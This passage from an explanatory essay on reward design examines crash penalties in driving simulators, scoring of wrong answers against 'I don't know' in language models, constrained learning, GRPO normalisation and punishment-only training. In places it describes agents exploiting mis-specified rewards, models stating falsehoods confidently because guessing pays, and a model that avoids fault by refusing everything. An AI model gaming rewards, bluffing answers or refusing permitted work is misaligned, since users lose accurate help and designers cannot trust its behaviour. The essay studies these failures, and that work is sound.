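| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1 trip in 26 |

(The paper prints −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but its own formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the risk it reports.)

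In the first two tasks, the penalty is small compared with the rewards for progress. The highway car loses 10 points for a collision but earns 1 point per step at top speed. Knox and colleagues assume 30 steps a second, so it can earn the penalty back in a third of a second. In the town, the car earns 1 point for each metre of progress and loses 0.00002 points for a wreck, as much as it earns for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

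The intersection reward looks more sensible. The car gets +1 for crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. A crossing takes 20 steps and scores 0.8, waiting until the time limit takes 100 steps and scores −1, and a collision scores −10.1 with its step penalties included. Crossing and waiting therefore have equal expected reward when the probability of a collision is (0.8 + 1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.165. If waiting scored 0, that probability would be about 0.073. Applying the small step penalty to waiting, which the designers presumably did to discourage dawdling, more than doubles the crash risk the car should accept.

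Knox and colleagues converted these results into distances to compare them with human driving. The intersection reward allows a crash every 0.11 kilometres, and the crowd reward allows one every 1.02 kilometres. Even this stricter reward allows a crash rate about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

The calculations rely on assumed speeds and route lengths and ignore discounting, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error in the assumptions. One of the seven rewards that favour a crash was for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody. The papers examined closely date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research in simulators, so they aren't evidence of how companies train the cars on public roads.

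The final reward should express the risk that people accept, whatever the agent's current skill. A large penalty might teach a beginner never to move, because it crashes constantly. Knox and colleagues say the designer can avoid this by starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a fixed crash penalty, chosen by hand, as the simplest way to include safety in a driving reward. Such a penalty punishes a gentle bump as much as a high-speed collision, and it doesn't punish a near miss at all. Making the penalty grow with the car's speed, as the crowd reward does, fixes the first problem. The review found no safety standard that specifies what a driving reward should contain.

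### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

A language model that answers questions faces a choice like the car's. Giving an answer is like setting out on a trip, a wrong answer is like a crash, and "I don't know" is like staying parked. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know" and may score higher.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason language models state falsehoods confidently. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

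The remedy is to penalize wrong answers, as some school exams do. Let c be the probability that the model's answer is right and P the penalty for a wrong one. With 0 for "I don't know", answering scores better when

c − (1 − c)P > 0, or c > P/(1 + P)

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, the designer sets P = t/(1 − t).

| Confidence required | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
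| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for a confidence threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.

A designer who wants to avoid negative scores can give 1 for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The threshold is still t, because an agent with probability c of being right scores c on average by answering and t by saying "I don't know". At t = 0.75, "I don't know" earns three quarters of a point, which makes it easier to see how generous the scheme is.

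Kalai and colleagues propose these penalties mainly for tests, and they want each question to state the threshold. Otherwise, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one could depend on a penalty that was never stated. They concede that the ideal penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but that this is impractical because the harm varies too much between users and uses. Their scheme also treats all errors as equally bad, so a wrong birthday loses as many points as a wrong dose of medicine.

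Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a reward of this type for training. They gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50%. For comparison, they trained the same model with −1 for anything other than a right answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult:

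| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points compared with the two-valued reward. That is a good trade for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. The drop in right answers was larger on average over four sets of questions, where right answers fell from 52.2% to 44.4% and wrong ones from 47.7% to 18.8%.

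The result does not show that these three values are the best. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. *KARL* (2026) describes how fixed values of +1, 0 and −1 can lead a model to give up on questions before it has found any right answers. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated the model's confidence from its several attempts at each question and used this estimate during training to adjust the reward for not answering. Their method beat the fixed values on 17 of 31 datasets, a small advantage.

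Designers can avoid choosing a confidence threshold during training if the model reports its confidence, because each user can then decide how much to require. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a Brier score to the reward for correctness. This score penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. If the model is right 70% of the time on questions of some type, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.3.

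### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

Many people find it easier to say "at most one crash in a million trips" than to decide how large the penalty for a crash should be. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state such a limit, d, directly. The agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected harm at or below d.

A common method still uses a penalty during training but adjusts its weight, written λ (lambda). The agent learns from

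reward − λ × harm

After each stretch of training, the program measures how much harm the agent causes. It raises λ if the harm is above d. If the harm is below d, it lowers λ, but never below 0.

For example, suppose a taxi can drive fast, earning 10 points per trip with 3 crashes per million trips, or slowly, earning 8 points per trip with 0.5 crashes per million. The limit is 1 crash per million. When the penalty per crash, λ, is 0, the taxi learns to drive fast and breaks the limit, so λ rises. Once λ exceeds 800,000, the penalty for the 2.5 extra crashes per million trips outweighs the 2 extra points per trip, and the taxi slows down. It is now safer than the limit requires, so λ falls again and ends up hovering around 800,000.

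The best policy within the limit is to drive fast on one trip in five. This gives exactly 1 crash per million trips and an average reward of 8.4. As with the foraging animal, no fixed penalty can make this mixture better than both pure strategies.

A limit also keeps its meaning when other rewards change. If the designer doubles the reward for a trip but forgets to raise the crash penalty, the crash risk worth accepting for that trip roughly doubles. With a limit on the crash rate, λ adjusts and the permitted rate stays the same.

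But someone still has to choose the limit, and that choice implies an exchange rate between crashes and points. In the taxi example, the rate is 800,000 points per crash when a trip earns about 10, and the designer should ask whether she would defend that figure. Once the taxi is within the limit, it has no reason to become safer, even if it would give up very few points by doing so. And a limit on the average allows a policy that is very dangerous on a few streets if it is safe enough elsewhere.

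The method also needs a good measurement of the harm, which is hard to get for rare events. If a taxi completes three million trips without crashing, we can be about 95% confident that its crash rate is below one per million trips. A designer would want to run those trips in a simulator, especially because the agent can exceed the limit while λ is still rising.

### When no penalty is large enough or small enough

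Sometimes no penalty weight produces the behaviour the designer wants. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments in SafeLife, a grid game in which patterns of cells grow, move and die according to simple rules. The agent has a task and loses reward for disrupting patterns that are not part of it. The experimenters trained agents on three tasks, using many penalty weights.

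In one task, agents had to build patterns in marked squares, with other patterns in the way. Some earned a fairly high reward and others did little damage, but none did both. On a score that combined achievement, speed and damage, every agent did worse than one that never moved.

In an easier task, the agents had to remove patterns. Below a penalty weight of about 0.35, changing the weight made little difference to their success or to the damage they caused. Above that, success dropped quickly, and the damage fell to near zero only after the agents had stopped doing the task. At weights in between, the agents did the task badly and still caused damage, so a designer could not gain a little safety by giving up a little performance.

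In the third task, the agents had to reach an exit. They could cross a region of fragile green patterns or one of yellow patterns that soon recovered from any disturbance. Larger penalties reduced the damage, but the agents did not reliably learn to take the yellow route at any penalty weight.

The exit task suggests that the agents had not learned to tell fragile patterns from robust ones, and a larger penalty alone does not teach that distinction. These are small agents in an artificial game, and a better learning method might succeed with the same penalties. Still, if damage and success both fall as the penalty increases, the designer should look at what the agent can perceive and how it learns before changing the penalty again.

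### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers pick some numbers, train an agent, watch what it does and change the numbers. According to Knox's slides, 92% of the 24 reinforcement-learning experts in a survey published in 2023 by Serena Booth, Knox and colleagues had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

A designer who tunes a reward risks fitting it to one training set-up. Booth and colleagues tested this in the food-and-water grid that Singh, Lewis and Barto had used, comparing reward functions under different learning algorithms, settings and versions of the task. A reward that performed best in one set-up could do worse than the alternatives in another. The designer may not notice, because she usually tests the reward only with the algorithm she used to tune it. She may also tune on short training runs and then train the final agent for much longer.

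Knox and colleagues also object in principle to tuning a reward by trial and error. The reward is supposed to define the task, and if a designer lowers the crash penalty because her agent learns slowly, she has changed the task to suit the learner. They accept trial and error in two cases. She may tune extra rewards meant only to help learning, if she keeps them separate from the true reward. She may also correct the true reward when the agent's behaviour shows she had misunderstood what she wanted.

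Some researchers have automated the process of testing and revising a reward. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, had GPT-5 write several reward programs for a simulated robot. After the robot had trained with each, GPT-5 used videos of the results to describe the failures and revise the best program. In one task, a humanoid was supposed to push a package with both hands but leaned on it with its torso. The revised program rewarded forward movement only while both hands were touching the package.

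On four whole-body tasks, the resulting behaviour scored 0.70 out of 1 for following the instructions. Rewards from Eureka, an earlier system that revises its programs without watching videos, scored 0.47, and rewards written by people scored 0.25. Another model, GPT-4.1, gave these scores, so they may partly reflect biases that the two models share. The method still relies on trial and error, and the comparison used only one learning algorithm, so it doesn't show whether the rewards would work with another.

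### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Designers who tune a reward often add points for things that usually lead to success. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) use a three-state example to show how badly this can fail.

Suppose a delivery robot spends most of its time in a depot waiting for orders, where its reward is 0. When an order arrives, it can go to a loading bay, which is only a means to making the delivery. Each step in the bay gives a reward of −1 for rent. The delivery earns a large reward M, and the robot then returns to the depot.

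Suppose that M is 100 and that an order takes 98 steps to arrive on average. A full cycle then takes 100 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the designer decides that loading is a good sign and changes the reward for the bay from −1 to M/20, which is 5. Under the new reward, a robot that keeps delivering earns (100 + 5)/100 = 1.05 per step, while one that stays in the bay forever earns 5 per step. The robot therefore stays in the bay, where it loses 1 per step by the true reward, the worst average any policy can have.

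The mistaken reward ranks the three states sensibly, with the delivery far above the loading bay and the loading bay above the depot. It fails because the robot can collect the small reward at every step but the large one only rarely. In this example, any reward above about 1.01 for the loading bay, roughly 1% of the reward for a delivery, keeps the robot there. Van Roy states a general theorem that if a reward mixes in even a small fixed share of a state's value, the policy that maximises it is the worst possible one when M is large enough and orders are rare enough.

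A state's value already includes the rewards likely to follow, so a designer who rewards the robot for being in promising states counts those later rewards twice. If she wants to give the robot a hint, she can use a potential, which adds no reward for staying in the bay.

The rewards that encourage a style of driving have the same kind of flaw. One penalizes lane changes, presumably because good drivers don't weave through traffic. The penalty also discourages changing lanes to keep away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably, which a good driver would do.

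### A design procedure from 2026

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a procedure meant to avoid these mistakes and to be usable by non-experts.

The designer first lists her objectives and asks why each one matters, until she reaches the things she wants for their own sake. For a car journey, she wants to avoid traffic and construction to save time, and to avoid tolls to save money. She then chooses a measure for each basic objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds and its cost in dollars.

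Next, she draws a diagram of which measurements affect which others and gives each one a cost, such as the expense of collecting it. She can leave out a measurement if the chosen ones already account for all its direct causes. If hard braking were the only cause of both passenger discomfort and worn brake pads, measuring the braking would be enough. A standard algorithm finds the sufficient set with the lowest total cost. Using that set also helps to avoid counting the same outcome twice.

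Finally, she sets the weights by answering questions about invented outcomes. Suppose she thinks saving a minute is worth between nothing and a dollar. If she would pay $5 to save ten minutes, a minute is worth at least 50 cents to her. If she would not pay $7.50, it is worth at most 75 cents. Each answer halves the range, so after ten questions it is about a tenth of a cent wide. When there are more measurements to weigh, the algorithm picks questions that cut the remaining set of possible weights roughly in half.

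Asking why each objective matters is a good way to avoid rewarding a means as an end. But the middle step can undo this, because it lets the designer replace an outcome with its cause. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a measure for avoiding collisions, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a child would score badly on it. The substitution is safe only if the diagram includes every important cause and the agent has no good reason to do what is being measured.

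The algorithm asks a question only if either answer would be consistent with the earlier answers. A careless early answer can therefore rule out the right weights, and no later answer will conflict with it and reveal the mistake. A designer could repeat a few questions at the end as a check. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so we don't yet know whether people who use the procedure write better rewards.

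### A check to run before training

The designer can test a reward by hand calculation, whatever method produced it. One example is the can-collecting robot's reward, which is +1 per can and −3 for a rescue.

1. **Rank a few outcomes by hand.** Include a success, a failure and doing nothing. With a low battery, the robot might search and find two cans, go straight to the charger, or run flat. The office manager ranks them in that order.
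2. **Compute the return of each outcome.** Ignoring what happens afterwards, they score 2, 0 and −3, so the order is right.
3. **Find the indifference point.** It is (2 − 0)/(2 + 3) = 0.4, so the robot should search whenever its chance of running flat is below 40%.
4. **Compare it with the risk that people would accept.** If the manager would tolerate a rescue on at most one search in twenty, the penalty should be 2 × 19 = 38 instead of 3.

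## What negative rewards do while the agent learns

We can calculate by hand which behaviour a reward favours, but the agent still has to find that behaviour. Two rewards that rank every policy in the same order can train an agent differently, because early in training it acts on poor estimates or a few samples. How much a reward's sign matters depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and similar algorithms estimate values and choose the action with the highest estimate, while the usual methods for language models change the probabilities of outputs directly.

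### Negative rewards and untried actions

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two lifts each morning. Taking the left lift gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the right one gives 1, but the robot's estimates for both start at 0. It takes the left lift first, and its estimate for that lift rises above 0. If it always picks the lift with the higher estimate, it never tries the right one. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes them to −1.5 and −1. Now the robot's estimate for the left lift falls below 0 after one trip, so it tries the right one. It switches between the lifts until its estimate for the left one falls below −1, and then it always takes the right one.

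Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) describe the general rule in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. Adding b to every reward adds b/(1 − γ) to every true value. An agent whose estimates start at 0 learns exactly as if it had the original rewards and its estimates had started at −b/(1 − γ). If b is −0.5 and γ is 0.99, the equivalent starting estimate is 50 for every action. Each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to actions it hasn't tried. Wiewiora had proved a similar result for potentials in small tasks, and Sun and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks.

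Rewards at or below zero encourage exploration if the agent's value estimates start near zero. In a maze where the only reward was +1 at the far corner, subtracting a constant from every reward made Q-learning much faster. It also worked better than a bonus for visiting rarely seen squares. The agent can collect such a bonus only after reaching a new square, whereas starting estimates that are high relative to the rewards make the square attractive before the first visit.

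The same reasoning explains why a bonus for novelty can slow exploration. Random network distillation, a popular method, gives the agent extra reward in unfamiliar situations. At the start everything is unfamiliar, so the bonus amounts to a positive shift in every reward, which makes untried actions look worse than tried ones. In five exploration tasks, a neural-network version of Q-learning did worse with this bonus than without it. The bonus helped when Sun and colleagues subtracted a constant from it so that it was never positive.

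A positive shift is useful in offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour and can't explore. If it overrates an action it hasn't tried, it can't test the action and correct the mistake. With two standard offline methods, a positive shift improved the results and a negative one made them worse. A designer who doesn't know which shift she needs can train several value estimates at once, each with a different shift. With shifts of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, this method beat the unmodified algorithm in all five simulated walking and running tasks.

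Sun and colleagues have no theory for choosing the constant to add to the reward. Adding it is exactly equivalent to changing the agent's starting estimates only in a task that never ends, because otherwise it can change the best policy. Some of their test tasks do end. A designer who only wants more exploration can set high starting estimates directly, without changing the reward.

### Subtracting the average reward

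A shift in the rewards can also make learning harder. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a loop of three states in which the step from A to B earns 3 and the other two steps earn nothing, so the average reward is 1 per step. With γ at 0.99, the values of A, B and C are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Nearly all of each value is the same constant, the average reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 here. The constant doesn't affect the choice between actions, but the agent has to learn it separately for each state. A 2% error in one estimate can hide the difference between the best state and the worst.

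To fix this, they keep a running estimate of the average reward and subtract it from each reward before learning. The three values then become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another, so a plain average would describe the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory actions, rather than the one it is learning about. For Q-learning, they therefore update the estimate with the same prediction error that updates the values.

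In their main test, jobs of four priorities arrive at a set of servers, and the agent earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 for accepting one. With γ at 0.999, the estimates that ordinary Q-learning used to choose actions averaged about 1,434 in size, compared with 0.51 after centring. In separate versions of the task, the researchers added −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward, which doesn't change the best policy because the task never ends. Ordinary Q-learning's learning speed varied widely between versions, while the centred agent behaved almost identically in all of them.

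A later comparison, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), reports that centring raised the reward per step in simulated robot tasks by an average of 8.5% to 158%, depending on the algorithm. These percentages also depend on where the designer sets zero. A rise from 1 to 2 is 100%, but if the designer had added 10 to every reward, the same improvement would be a rise from 11 to 12, or about 9%.

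Centring isn't suitable for tasks that end. In a maze that gives −1 at every step, subtracting the average would make every reward 0, so the agent would have no reason to get out. In tasks that continue, centring removes most of the effect that Sun and colleagues describe, because once the agent has learned the average, it no longer matters whether the designer wrote punishments or rewards.

### How a language model learns from a score

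Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives the answer y to a question, and R(y) the reward for that answer. The expected reward is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible answers. Writing ∇ for the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that a quantity grows fastest, we get

∇ Σ π(y)R(y) = Σ R(y)∇π(y) = Σ π(y) × R(y)∇log π(y)

The last step works because ∇log π(y) is ∇π(y) divided by π(y). The result is an average over the model's own answers, so a program can estimate it by sampling. The program draws an answer, gets the reward and moves the parameters a little along R(y)∇log π(y). A positive reward makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a reward of 0 leaves the parameters unchanged. Ronald Williams published this policy gradient method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

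Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, W, and the model gives each a third of the time. The model keeps a score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities. After a reward of 1, the sampled answer's score rises by 1 minus its probability, and every other answer's score falls by that answer's own probability. A reward of −1 changes each score by the same amount in the opposite direction.

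| Sampled answer | Change in the scores of A, B and W with rewards of 1 and 0 | The same with rewards of 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2/3, −1/3, −1/3 | None |
| B | −1/3, +2/3, −1/3 | None |
| W | None | +1/3, +1/3, −2/3 |
| Average | +1/9, +1/9, −2/9 | +1/9, +1/9, −2/9 |

Rewarding right answers and punishing wrong ones produce the same change on average. More generally, Davis and Recht (2025) prove in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that if right answers get the weight b and wrong ones the weight a, the average update depends only on b − a. Rewards of +1 and −1 give twice the difference that rewards of 1 and 0 do, which has the same effect on average as doubling the size of each training step.

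### How normalising removes the sign

Most programs don't use the raw reward as the weight. The group procedure for verifiable rewards, known as GRPO, uses the normalised reward, which is the distance from the group's average in standard deviations. With two right answers out of eight, it makes no difference whether the designer scores answers by 1 and 0 or by +1 and −1:

| Rewards for right and wrong | Average | Standard deviation | Weight of a right answer | Weight of a wrong answer |
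|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| +1 and −1 | −0.5 | 0.866 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The weights would also be the same for rewards of 10 and 9, or of 1 and −100. *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the weights as √((1 − q)/q) for a right answer and −√(q/(1 − q)) for a wrong one, where q is the share of right answers in the group. Neither formula includes the reward values the designer chose, so raising the penalty for wrong answers from 1 to 100 in such a program has no effect.

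Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. Davis and Recht show that, in an idealised case, this division makes GRPO maximise the average of a rescaled probability of a right answer (the arcsine of the probability's square root) instead of the average probability itself. They see no reason to prefer this scale to the plain probability.

The size of a penalty matters again when there are three possible rewards. Suppose a group contains one right answer worth 1, one "I don't know" worth 0 and two wrong answers. If each wrong answer earns −1, the weights are about 1.51 for the right answer, 0.30 for "I don't know" and −0.90 for each wrong one. If each earns −9, the weights are about 1.10, 0.89 and −1.00. The larger penalty gives "I don't know" nearly as much weight as the right answer, because normalising shifts and rescales the rewards but keeps the relative distances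 between them.

### Groups in which every answer is wrong

If all the answers in a group are wrong, each reward equals the average, so every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group, even if the designer set each reward to −1. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that, with 16 answers per question, nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in the training of a Llama model, and about 35% still were at the end.

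One proposal is to punish confident mistakes more. A wrong answer gets a reward of −π/(D − π), where π is the model's probability for that answer and D depends on how many right answers the question has. If there is only one right answer, D is 1. A wrong answer that the model gives half the time then gets −1, and one that it gives a tenth of the time gets about −0.11. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards now differ, so the weights are no longer 0. On the MATH benchmark, models from the Llama and Qwen families did better with this change than with ordinary GRPO, and the gains were mostly on the harder problems.

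The program still normalises these rewards. In a group of the two wrong answers just described, the average is about −0.56, so the weights are −1 and +1, and the less confident mistake becomes more likely even though it earned a penalty. Feng and colleagues want the model to try less likely answers, and sometimes one of these leads towards the truth, but the reward doesn't indicate whether it does.

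A model that never produces a right answer needs feedback other than rewards for right answers and punishments for wrong ones. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation (*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, 2026). A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it learned it after a delay of about 40 training steps, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. Punishing each wrong sentence would hardly have helped, because there are far too many to rule out one at a time. The researchers argue that partial credit, such as a score for how closely the output matches the quotation, can teach a model even behaviour it almost never shows at first.

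### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested how much a model learns from punishment alone. The paper calls this negative reinforcement, though psychologists would not. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight answers per problem. One version of each model learned only from its right answers, with a reward of +1, and another only from its wrong answers, with a reward of −1. They had to switch off reward normalisation, which would have turned each set of identical rewards into weights of 0.

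They then measured how often a model solved a problem in one attempt and how often at least one of many attempts succeeded. A model that has learned a single reliable method does well on the first measure, while the second also depends on how varied its attempts are. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and two mathematics competitions:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts | AMC23, 1 attempt | AMC23, 256 attempts |
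|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO, an older method | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Right answers +0.1, wrong answers −1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

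Punishment alone raised the success rate on MATH from 63.2% to 75.7% at one attempt, almost as much as the standard methods, and did not lower it at 256 attempts. Training on right answers alone gave a similar gain at one attempt but made the model's attempts less varied. By four attempts, its success rate on MATH was 81.6%, below the untrained model's 83.7%. The competition results are less certain because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the lead of 53.3% over 46.7% is a difference of two problems.

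Qwen3-4B can write out long reasoning before it answers, but the researchers trained it with this mode off. After training only on wrong answers, it solved 94.0% of the MATH problems in one attempt, close to the original model's 94.5% with the mode on. Training with GRPO brought it to 93.9%. Training only on right answers brought no improvement.

Zhu and colleagues explain the results by how punishment redistributes probability. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, a right one 30% and nonsense 10%, punishing the wrong answer raises the score of the right one three times as much as that of the nonsense. Punishment therefore moves the model towards other answers that were already likely. It also stops once the model no longer makes the mistake, whereas rewards keep making the most likely answer to a problem more likely after the model has mastered it.

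### Whether punishment really teaches more

The two objectives are equivalent as Zhu and colleagues first write them. Training on right answers maximises their total probability, and training on wrong answers minimises theirs. The two totals add up to 1, so raising the first lowers the second by the same amount. This equivalence is an inference from Zhu and colleagues' definitions, not a result they report, but Davis and Recht's theorem leads to the same conclusion, because the weights on right and wrong answers differ by 1 in both cases. For the mixture of +0.1 and −1 they differ by 1.1, so its objective is also the same, apart from scale.

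The differences in the table must come from how the program estimates and applies the updates, and luck in sampling is a likely cause. In the example with answers A, B and W, rewarding and punishing give the same update on average, but single updates differ. If the model happens to give A first, a reward makes A more likely than B, although B is just as good. The model then gives A more often, so A is rewarded more often. Punishing W raises the probabilities of A and B equally. With unlimited samples and small steps the luck would even out, but with eight answers per problem it can build up until the model no longer gives B. That would explain why reward alone reduced variety.

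The program also departs from the simple objective. It uses each batch of answers for more than one update, so some updates rely on answers from a slightly older version of the model. It stops raising the probability of a token in a right answer once that probability has grown by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a wrong answer once it has shrunk by 20%. Some of the one-sided versions' advantage over GRPO and PPO could come from leaving out the penalty that those two included for drifting away from the original model.

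One way to test the sampling explanation is to draw many more answers per problem and update the model once per batch. If luck in sampling is the cause, the gap between training on right answers and training on wrong ones should shrink.

Chen and colleagues give another reason to doubt that wrong answers contain special information. A model's answers are a mixture of right and wrong ones, so subtracting the wrong part from the whole gives the right part. Suppose a model gives A half the time and B and W a quarter of the time each, and only W is wrong. Removing W leaves A and B in the proportion two to one, which is what a model trained only on the right answers would learn. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training only on wrong answers reaches the same result. With realistic amounts of data, though, they found that using both kinds of answer worked much better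 than using only the right ones.

Zhu and colleagues report that training on wrong answers alone makes the model worse after hundreds of updates, while training that also gives a small reward for right answers stays stable. They worked only with Qwen models, which start with strong mathematical ability. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeats the one-sided training on three models, but one is the Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Zhu and colleagues used, another is also a Qwen model, and the third is built on one. Feng and colleagues mention work by Arnal and colleagues in which giving wrong answers less weight helped when the answers came from a different version of the model. The evidence supports keeping the wrong answers and monitoring how varied the outputs remain, but it does not support leaving out the right answers.

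### A broader case for prohibitions

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) uses results like these to support a much larger claim, that developers should mainly teach models what people reject. Cheng argues that no list can capture what people prefer, because it depends on context and on many qualities at once, while what they reject is a finite set of separate faults. An observer can check for these faults one by one, such as a false statement or instructions for a weapon. In Cheng's account, each new prohibition rules out more answers until almost any that remain are acceptable. The position paper contains no new experiments.

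The mathematics results are poor evidence for this. The same program marked the right and the wrong answers, so neither kind was easier to check. An arithmetic question has one right answer and infinitely many wrong ones, which is the opposite of what Cheng describes. Punishment worked because the models already gave the right answers a reasonable probability, and it would have done little for the model that almost never produced the film quotation.

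Prohibitions also don't penalise inaction. A model that refuses every request breaks no rule against falsehood or weapons, just as the SafeLife agent that never moved damaged nothing. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and proposes prohibitions mainly for safety, accuracy and consistency. This narrower proposal is reasonable and resembles keeping a limit on harm separate from the reward. But it assumes that some faults are easy to recognise, and training on wrong answers in mathematics doesn't test that assumption.

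### Punishment in people and animals

Psychologists have long doubted that punishment is reward with the sign reversed. In 1911 Edward Thorndike proposed a symmetrical law in which satisfying results strengthen a response and annoying ones weaken it. By the early 1930s he had largely given up the claim about weakening, after experiments in which hearing "wrong" did little to stop people from repeating an answer.

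Kubanek, Snyder and Abrams (2015), in *Reward and punishment act as distinct factors in guiding behavior*, found a different asymmetry. People made a series of choices and gained or lost varying amounts of money tokens, with each outcome independent of the one before. They tended to repeat a choice after a gain, and more so after larger gains. After a loss they tended to avoid the choice, but a large loss had no more effect than a small one. Kubanek and colleagues conclude that gains and losses are separate influences on behaviour. The experiment measured only how modest losses affected the next choice, so it doesn't show that people ignore the size of a serious harm.

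Some evidence from neuroscience suggests that the brain has a separate system for predicting punishment. This may be partly because nerve cells cannot easily represent negative quantities, but there is also a computational argument for a separate system. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available there. If a robot can step from a ledge onto a platform worth 1 or into a drop worth −10, Q-learning values the ledge at about 1, since a perfect robot would always choose the platform. But a robot that is still learning will sometimes step into the drop. A second system that predicts the worst outcome would mark the ledge as dangerous, and the robot could weigh both predictions. In simulated tests, agents built this way learned faster at the start and behaved more safely.

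A designer can therefore have good reasons to keep punishments in a separate channel, whether or not brains do. Despite the human results, the size of a penalty can affect how a machine learns. In Q-learning, for instance, raising a penalty from 1 to 10 lowers the updated estimate by nine times the step size, as far as the same change in a reward would raise it. In GRPO with two possible rewards, the size of the penalty has no effect, but neither does the size of the reward, so GRPO doesn't show the asymmetry that Kubanek and colleagues found in people.

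## Rewards and punishments given by people

A reward can also come directly from a person, who praises or scolds a robot as it works or picks the better of two answers. The reward is a message about what the person wants, and the learner has to interpret it. Q-learning treats the reward as a quantity to collect. A learner could instead treat praise as evidence that its last action was right. Both interpretations lead to the same behaviour when there is only one action to teach, such as pressing a lever, but they can lead to very different behaviour in a task with several steps.

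### Praise that a literal learner can exploit

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog on a grid of nine squares. The dog had to get from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right corner without entering a garden. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and the garden filled the other four squares. After each step, the teacher chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding at −0.5, doing nothing at 0 and praise at +0.5.

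Suppose a teacher praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one. The dog has reached the top left corner, two steps from the house, and walks this lap:

| Step | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, along the path | Praise | +0.5 |
| Down, into the garden | Scolding | −0.5 |
| Left, back onto the path | Praise | +0.5 |
| Up, along the path | Praise | +0.5 |

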